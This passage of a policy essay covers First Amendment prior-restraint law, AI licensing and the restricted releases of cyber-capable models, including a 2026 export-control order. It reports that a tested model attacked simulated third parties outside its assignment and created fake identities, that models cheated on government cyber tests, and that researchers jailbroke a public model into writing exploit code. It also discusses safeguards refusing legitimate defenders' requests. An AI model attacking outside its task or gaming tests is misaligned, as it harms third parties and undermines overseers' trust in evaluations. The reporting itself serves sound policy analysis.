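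The government had also sued without relying on any act of Congress, as Black pointed out. A licensing law passed by Congress would be easier to defend, though a statute cannot override the First Amendment.

In 1979 a court found that the government had met this burden, and stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put the article together from unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9, after hearing from both sides, and a longer injunction later that month. He ruled that the government had met the standards in both the Atomic Energy Act and Justice Stewart's opinion.

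Experts on both sides agreed that the article was accurate, according to EBSCO. Government witnesses said it could help others build a bomb, while defence witnesses said scientists already knew its contents. Today this would be called a dispute about marginal risk. Other publications then printed the information, the government abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right.

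Warren had two advantages that a judge in an AI case would probably lack. Congress had passed a law specifically covering this kind of information, and nobody disputed what a hydrogen bomb could do. Even so, the restraint stopped protecting anyone as soon as somebody else published the information. A ban on releasing an AI model that a competitor could soon match would have the same weakness.

### Procedure for licences, and the encryption cases

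In these two cases the government had to go to a judge before it could stop publication, whereas under a licence an official decides first. Maryland used to require cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman, a theatre owner, showed one without submitting it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure did too little to protect speech, but it did not forbid all licensing of films.

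In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher draw four conditions from this case and related ones. The licensing authority must have clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher support requiring government approval for AI models, so they are trying to find a version that would survive in court.

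Most proposals for AI licences conflict with the condition that the state bear the burden of proof. Under the process in *Certified Safe*, as in aviation, the developer has to show that its product meets the requirements. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, the agency would have to justify blocking it. A law could reconcile the two by requiring the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, and requiring the agency to prove to a judge that those results justify a refusal. An agency with vague criteria and no deadline would probably lose even if the danger were real.

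The closest precedents for licensing AI models come from encryption. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export strong encryption software, arguing that it could help foreign enemies keep their messages secret. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the human-readable text of a program. A federal district court agreed that his code was speech, so the government had to defend its licensing rules as a prior restraint. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version a computer runs. They also note that the *Bernstein* decision does not bind other courts.

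Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), as Mark and Scher summarise it, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But when a court weighs the government's interest in regulating code, it must also consider what the code can do. This standard is less demanding than Stewart's wording, because the government need not show that disaster will surely follow.

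### Is a model speech or a machine?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and the standard of proof depends largely on the answer. On Mark and Scher's analysis, the likely standards are roughly as follows. (The last row covers the possibility that a court sees no speech at all.)

| Government measure | Likely standard | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing AI research | Classic prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
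| Refusal to allow a model because of what it tells users | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring |
| Rule that applies regardless of what the model says | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest and a substantial relation to it |
| Rule on training or weights that a court treats as conduct | Ordinary review of economic regulation | A rational connection to a legitimate aim |

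Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably not model weights, because nobody debates a model's billions of numbers one by one and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine, much as object code does. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose fire exits the state can regulate even though engineers use its plans to communicate ideas.

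The comparison to an industrial plant works quite well for training. A developer that runs 100,000 chips for three months is operating such a plant, regardless of what it wants the model to produce. The comparison works less well for release, because a developer that posts weights online is publishing a file that researchers want to study, and the model's main output is language. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write. A government that controls which models people may use therefore has some control over what they write and read, even if the weights themselves are not speech.

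Mark and Scher also consider the objection that mandatory safety tests could change what models say on other subjects. Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code sometimes made it give malicious responses in unrelated conversations, and developers do not fully understand why. Mark and Scher reply that such tests are meant to prevent dangerous conduct and that a better understanding of models could reduce the side effects. That improvement depends on future research, but a judge would have to assess the tests that exist at the time.

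A licensing requirement triggered by a compute threshold would probably face intermediate scrutiny, because the threshold does not depend on the content of a model's output. A court might apply strict scrutiny if the trigger were instead a test for instructions on making biological weapons, since that test is applied directly to the text. The test is aimed more precisely at the danger, but it could be harder to defend unless the court regards the instructions as a tool for crime rather than as speech.

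Even strict scrutiny does not always require proof of imminent harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help, and the government did not have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that harms that have not yet happened can justify an AI licence. *Holder* fits a ban on supplying a model to a terrorist group better than a ban on releasing one to everybody, since most users of a publicly released model would be harmless.

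Intermediate scrutiny also requires evidence. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court said the government must show that the harms are real, not merely conjectural. But courts have been fairly willing to uphold restrictions on what software does. Mark and Scher cite one case in which a court let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, and others about code that helps people make untraceable guns.

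Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend. A paper on a more efficient training method might eventually contribute to a dangerous model, but someone would first have to obtain the chips, train the model and misuse it. Damage that depends on all these steps is hard to call "immediate". Mark and Scher acknowledge that no clear precedent allows prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

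### The case for demanding proof

People who want the state to prove necessity worry partly about pretext, because officials who only have to mention safety can use it to protect a favoured company, punish a critic or pursue industrial policy. Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* warns that environmental and zoning rules can "mask" restrictions aimed at particular uses of computing, such as cryptocurrency mining. Requiring evidence makes such motives harder to hide. A judge can ask, for example, why a restriction meant to prevent attacks on hospitals covers only one company and not its equally capable rivals.

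Officials also make honest mistakes, and these are more common than one might expect when dangerous models are rare. Suppose two of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and a test detects 90 percent of the dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. For every 100 models, the agency would flag on average 1.8 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones. If it blocked every flagged model, about 84 percent of the blocked models would be safe. Requiring a second, independent test before a refusal would reduce that share considerably.

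Regulators' incentives make such mistakes worse. An agency that approves a model later used in an attack can expect hearings and headlines. If it wrongly refuses one, hardly anyone will notice, because nobody can identify the patients or small firms that the model would have helped. Unless the state bears the burden of proof, a cautious official therefore has a strong reason to refuse.

Licensing also burdens the liberty of everyone who has to ask permission, not only those who intend harm. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC Action urges governments to concentrate on "tangible, evidence-based threats" and to punish illegal conduct instead of regulating the tool. The technology trade association NetChoice (2026), testifying for the same bill, argued that the cost of compliance alone can amount to a ban. NetChoice represents companies that would save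 money under the bill, but its point is correct for a researcher or small firm that cannot afford a long application.

The most persuasive argument for putting the burden of proof on the state is that a developer cannot prove that a general-purpose model will never help anyone do serious harm. If the law required that proof, the state could refuse any model it chose.

### The case for acting before the proof arrives

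Those who favour precaution answer that some dangers become visible only when they do damage. Mark and Scher cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which the government set up after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Countries have often waited for an accident before regulating, and this works tolerably well when the first accident is small enough to learn from. There is no guarantee that an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control would be that small.

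This is one side of the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. A burden of proof decides in advance what happens when evidence is missing. If the burden is on the state, the developer may go ahead, and if it is on the developer, the developer has to wait. Neither outcome is neutral, and the reason the evidence is missing matters a great deal. A lack of evidence is a good reason to proceed if several careful tests found nothing, but it means very little if nobody has looked.

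Often only the developer can look for the danger, and in those cases the Montana standard has a serious flaw. It covers tests that restrict the use of computing, so the state might have to prove that a mandatory test before release is necessary. The state would then have to demonstrate the danger before it could run the test that might reveal it. A duty to report the results of the developer's own tests might avoid this problem because it doesn't restrict use. EU law handles the problem better by allowing an evaluation on much weaker grounds than it requires for an order to reduce a risk.

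Some evidence is also too dangerous to publish. To prove in open court that a model gives a working recipe for a pathogen, a government would have to publish the recipe. Leak cases have the same problem, and Mark and Scher note that officials often handle leaks informally because a trial could reveal more secrets.

Finally, Stewart's wording takes account of irreparable damage only if the damage is also immediate and sure to happen. If credible evidence showed that releasing a model's weights carried a 5 percent chance of killing a million people, the expected loss would be 50,000 lives, but nobody could say that release would "surely" cause those deaths. Stewart's standard, which was written for newspapers, would therefore allow the release, and few people would think that sensible.

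Supporters of this argument should have to explain how the harm would occur and give some evidence for each step, because otherwise the argument could justify any restriction.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to if a danger can be demonstrated before anyone is harmed. A model that breaks into a realistic practice network under controlled conditions has demonstrated an ability without hurting anyone. For hacking, there is now evidence from real attacks as well. Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had demonstrated AI destruction in September 2025, ten months before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack was far smaller than the catastrophes they had in mind, and the evidence for loss of human control remains much more indirect. A regulator required to demonstrate danger could therefore do so for some abilities but not for others.

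### Time limits, lighter burdens and closed hearings

Letting the state act on weaker evidence for a short time can reduce the conflict. Judge Warren meant his first order against *The Progressive* to last for the "shortest time possible" and scheduled a hearing for a week later. But the injunction that followed had no such limit, and according to *The H-Bomb Case* the restraint lasted six months and 19 days in all. Temporary restrictions are therefore much safer if they end automatically unless the government produces better evidence.

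How long a hold should last depends on the danger. Two weeks may be enough to test whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took months, so a short hold would have expired before the results. Holds during training also cost more than they first appear to. If 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each stand idle for 30 days, the developer loses $144 million, though it can often use the chips for other work. A hold on release leaves the chips available and usually does more to prevent irreversible harm.

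Another answer is to require less proof for lighter burdens. American constitutional law does this with its different levels of scrutiny, and the break-even rule supports it. In the rule's first example, a restriction that cost $1 billion needed a 5 percent probability of harm to be worthwhile. A reporting duty that costs $10 million and prevents the same share of the harm needs a probability of only 0.05 percent. A reporting duty will usually prevent less harm than a licence would, but even one that prevents far less can be worth its cost.

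A law might therefore require reports when there are plausible grounds for concern, and tests when there is reason to suspect a particular ability. To refuse permission, the state would need evidence that the model has the ability and that its safeguards are inadequate. Some US bills would set a statutory standard for blocking a model. But courts would need to judge each requirement by its effect, because a dozen reporting duties can burden a small developer as much as a licence.

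Confidential review by a judge can help when the evidence would be dangerous to publish. In June 1979 Warren heard argument in a closed hearing on whether to lift his injunction. A court in an AI case could likewise examine a jailbreak or a test result without making it public. This would be particularly useful while the federal government keeps its framework for testing models secret.

A closed hearing still favours the government. Judges tend to defer on national security, few can assess a technical claim unaided, and outside experts cannot correct an error they never see. In the *Progressive* case, publication by others did more to test the government's claim that the information was secret than anything in the courtroom. The developer would need lawyers with security clearance, and the judge would need an independent technical adviser. The judge could also publish the harm the government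 alleges, the kind of test it relies on and the restriction's expiry date, since an attacker could not learn how to use the model from any of these.

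## Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A company that decides who may use its own model does not have to persuade a judge or meet the Montana standard. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected, and in September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest hacking functions to approved testers. Both companies wanted defenders to have these abilities before attackers did.

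### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The announcement gave no formal criteria for choosing them, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Participants could use the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws and to test whether someone could break into their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

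Anthropic feared that attackers would use a model like Mythos Preview to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, and use them to attack banks, hospitals or power grids. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

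Developers had repaired both flaws by the time of the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. This is a responsible way to handle unrepaired flaws, but it meant outsiders could not check the total.

In June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a press report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with protections that redirect some cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was now restricting particular functions instead of a whole model, which affects people doing ordinary tasks, such as writing letters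 or analysing spreadsheets, much less. The US export-control order followed within days of the release.

Since October 6, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three tiers of access to the company's strongest models, with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers face.

| Tier | Who may apply | What they may do | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Respond to attacks, analyse malware, check reported flaws | No default limit |
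| Red Team Access | Organisations | Attack systems with the owner's permission, write exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or flight software | High-risk attacks on critical systems, with permission | Up to 25 |

Individuals must prove their identity with an official document. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also carry out background checks, control the devices their staff use and show evidence of real security work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm needs separate approval to use the model for its clients.

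### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI was less certain about its model at first. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its internal safety rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached that level.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

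Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found a large improvement, but its results were less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several unknown flaws in widely used software, but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the "Elite" category. Whether Astra can attack "many" well-protected systems therefore depends on which systems one counts, and OpenAI applied its own definition. The label was a cautious choice that had little effect on most customers, because they could still use the model for other work.

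OpenAI gave full access to GPT-6 Astra to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reports that they include the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. Everyone else got a version with stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, so the company also uses filters and monitoring.

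OpenAI had said it would expand access for defenders through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for security professionals, but by the end of November the expansion was smaller than OpenAI had indicated. According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation is also approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for everyone without Red. Independent researchers can thus get reduced safeguards on Anthropic's strongest models but usually not on OpenAI's.

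### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Much of the independent evidence about these models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

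Within a month, a newer version of Claude Mythos did better, completing the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI findings quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an attack on industrial control systems that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and six with a rate of about 26 to 88 percent, so the rise from three to six could be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

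The simulation shows that the model can link many steps without a person directing each one, which short puzzles do not test. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no human defenders, lacked common security tools and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the model network access and told it to attack. A criminal would have to get into the network first and get around the model's safeguards.

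The April result may understate the danger because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while performance was still improving. That many tokens would cost $2,500 to $12,500 at Glasswing's list prices, depending on the mix of input and output, and a serious criminal group could afford much more. But AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so anyone reading a success rate needs to know how the model succeeded.

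These results also support a different remedy from Anthropic's. Glasswing was meant to repair unknown flaws in software that almost everyone uses, while AISI's evidence is strongest for attacks on badly protected networks. Giving Apple and Microsoft a model early does little to protect a school that has not installed last year's updates. AISI advised organisations to install updates regularly, control access and keep good logs.

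Another company soon had a comparable model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. It scored 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6 percent. Once customers could use GPT-5.5 with safeguards, the marginal risk of offering Mythos Preview was small with equally good safeguards but still considerable without them.

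### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September AISI also tested Astra in simulations where it had the opportunity to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install, so that one break-in reaches many victims. AISI used a pre-release version and switched off OpenAI's classifiers, which filter dangerous cyber activity. Astra completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

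However, Astra did well in OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed bait targets nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the bait in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for omitting the less flattering outside findings, including Astra's creation of fake identities, from its launch announcement. OpenAI did include them in the accompanying technical document.

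Both sets of results can be correct, since a model may respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. The 29.2 percent figure is good evidence that a perfect score in the company's test did not establish that Astra reliably respects limits. It is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks third parties in daily use, where tasks offer fewer opportunities and OpenAI's filters and monitors can stop the model.

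The argument for approved users also has a gap. Checking an applicant's identity helps against people with bad intentions, but in AISI's test nobody had asked for the attack. Approved defenders may face more of this risk than the public because they give the model difficult hacking tasks and use it with weaker safeguards. They need monitoring and secure test environments as well as vetting, particularly since agents at OpenAI and AISI have reached real systems during tests.

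### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says Glasswing was meant to give defenders "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. That window closes, at the latest, when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, because attackers can then use it without safeguards.

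Estimates of that delay differ somewhat. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, across many abilities. For cyber abilities, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer cyber estimate, from October, of six to seven months. The following forecast adds these delays to the dates when the two companies first gave selected users access.

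| Estimate | Open equivalent of Mythos Preview | Open equivalent of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, all abilities: 4 months | Early August 2026 | Early January 2027 |
| AISI, hacking: 4–7 months | Early August to early November 2026 | Early January to early April 2027 |
| Epoch, hacking: 6–7 months | Early October to early November 2026 | Early March to early April 2027 |

These dates are extrapolations from past models, and a particular ability may take longer to copy. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found in July that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, was still behind the best US closed models at hacking.

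Open models may not have come closer in ability, even though the delay is shorter. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months for cyber tasks, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the older pace, the leader could handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as a model six to ten months behind could. At the newer pace, the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a model four to seven months behind can. On this calculation, the gap in ability has hardly changed. The shorter delay matters more to defenders than the gap in ability, because people still have to review, test and install the repairs.

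Some attackers don't have to wait for open weights. A state might steal a model or build its own, and a criminal with an ordinary subscription might find a jailbreak. In February, AISI published an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. The restriction probably delays small criminal groups most.

The value of the delay depends on how quickly flaws are repaired. Suppose developers and users repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. They will have repaired 60 percent after four months and 80 percent after seven. If repairing half takes a year, those figures fall to 21 and 33 percent. A few companies can repair a self-updating browser within days, whereas the operators of a water plant may leave the same control software in place for years. A restricted release therefore helps most with software that can be updated quickly, and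 a few extra months do little for the plant unless somebody pays for the upgrade.

Some defenders also had a shorter window than others. Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview from April, but individual researchers could not apply for direct access to a Mythos model until October 6. By most of the estimates above, an equivalent open-weight model was then due within weeks or already overdue.

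### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The published evidence on how defenders used their head start covers flaws found more than flaws repaired. The repaired flaws that Anthropic described in April show that the model could find serious problems and that maintainers could fix them. But Anthropic's own team had found those flaws before the programme began, so they do not show what its partners achieved with access.

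OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives better figures, from a project with the security firm Trail of Bits that covers 41 open-source programs. It lists 858 findings, 263 patches and 143 patches that the programs' maintainers accepted. The number of accepted patches is about 17 percent of the number of findings. The share of serious flaws repaired could be higher, because some findings may be false or trivial and one patch can fix several problems. An accepted patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and in the meantime it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

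SecurityBrief Asia reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, identified more than 400 flaws in the core of a well-known operating system. OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and fix them. The article also reports that Google repaired a serious flaw in Chrome that OpenAI had found.

All this is reasonable evidence that defenders use these models to repair real software. It is much weaker evidence for restricting access, because nobody has compared the result with what defenders would have achieved if everyone had received the model on the same day. More defenders could then have searched for flaws, but so could attackers. In the break-even rule, r depends on that difference, and neither company has published enough to estimate it. It would help a great deal to know how many flaws experts have confirmed, how many days the typical repair took, and what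 share of users have installed it.

Judging by the figures, searching also no longer seems to be the slowest part of the work. Volunteers maintain many open-source programs, and a model that sends them hundreds of reports may only create a backlog. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and added $35 million in credits in August. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Credits pay for more searching and for drafting patches, but volunteers also need paid colleagues to review the patches.

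### A private company chooses the defenders

Glasswing gave Anthropic considerable influence over other companies' businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also comes from access to models. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies outside the programme had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had been members since it launched.

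One reply is that somebody has to choose who gets access, and the developer knows the model best. In April Anthropic also had to act quickly, and no public body had the authority and staff to do the job. The current process is much fairer than lobbying. Since October Anthropic's criteria have been public, and it aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

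Some of the unfairness remains. Anthropic planned to move existing Glasswing members into the top tier, whereas a newcomer has to show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. The company can also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the programme's rules contain no mention of an independent appeal. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for such projects in the medium term. That would be a sensible next step if the same companies did not fund the body. If a government selects the early users, as a later US framework allowed in another form, the state's interests replace the company's.

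### Researchers and small defenders left outside

Many defenders complained that models refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Such refusals are hard to avoid because a defender often has to attack a system to find out whether a flaw is real. OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately intended and could interrupt work unrelated to security.

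Formal requirements are harder for small organisations to meet. A testing firm without a well-known accreditation can still apply for Red Team Access, but it needs a company registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and documents from a recent job. A large bank can easily supply all of this, but two capable researchers whose firm is less than a year old cannot. Anthropic's reviews at this level were also taking longer than the promised two weeks because of high demand.

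Anthropic has partly extended the model's defensive benefits without having to trust more people. Since August, its enterprise customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot give the model other instructions. A product of this kind offers most of the defensive benefit with much less risk, because users cannot ask for a complete attack. The description of a flaw is still useful to an attacker, so the tool has to check that customers own the code. If such products work well, they weaken the case for excluding small defenders from a model's benefits, but they don't help researchers who want to study the model itself.

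### Danger as advertising

Claims of danger can be good for business, because a company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also saying that it is very capable. Fortune describes defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream for OpenAI, and Axios observes that selective access lets OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their models' most alarming abilities while keeping them away from attackers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likens Anthropic's launch to 2019, when OpenAI warned about the dangers of GPT-2, which looks harmless today, and at first withheld the full version.

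Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, thought the alarm about Mythos Preview was misplaced. The evidence supports a moderate version of this view. AISI's April test did not show that the model could defeat a well-defended network, and GPT-5.5 performed about as well within weeks, so Mythos Preview was not a unique danger for long. But the comparison with GPT-2 holds only in part, because AISI has no product to sell and found that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done. Concern that attacks on poorly protected organisations were about to become cheaper was justified, though the fear that any user could now bring down a bank was exaggerated.

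Commercial motives can also discourage developers from claiming that their models are dangerous. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for two months, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards. Talk of danger can also invite restrictions such as the June order against Fable 5. The $100 million in credits was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the figure reflects Anthropic's prices, not its costs. Outside tests are a better guide to the danger than either company's motives, provided the testers can publish results the developer dislikes.

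## The June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic itself decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. Two months later the US government took over that decision for the company's next two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. For 18 days, its order required an export licence before any foreign person could use either model.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public, with filters that block many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it. If Fable 5's safeguards failed completely, any customer would have the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

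Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a single anonymous source close to the company, who told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

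Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way round the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), a blog's collection of reactions, cites a Wall Street Journal report that conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prompted the government to act.

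Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The licence requirement took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

### The reason in the letter

Bloomberg and Reuters both obtained copies of the letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's article, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary". But according to Reuters, he warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

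These reports are compatible, because Lutnick named a harm and a kind of attacker but apparently gave no facts showing that the harm was likely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military intelligence activities the models would enable. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details, and said that officials had described the evidence to it only verbally.

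The public explanation, that somebody had jailbroken Fable 5, came from Anthropic and from people close to the administration. A foreign spy could use a jailbreak, but the jailbreak and the threat of spying are different grounds for a restriction. A company can repair a weak filter, but if it is told only that foreign intelligence services might use its product, it cannot know what would satisfy the government.

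### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, saying he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He attached a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100, all US companies or federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model.

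Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For those four days, the department decided which organisations could use a commercial AI model, as a licensing agency would, but without a licensing statute.

The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell it promptly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

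Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The word "approve" is odd because no law required anyone to approve the model. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had made testing before release voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

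David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, who still co-chairs a presidential council on science and technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government found the jailbreak, and officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Anthropic replied that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

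| Disputed point | Sacks's account | Anthropic's account | What others add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | The jailbreak could let people operate a cyberweapon | It gave access only to routine defensive work | An outside expert who read the Amazon report agrees with Anthropic |
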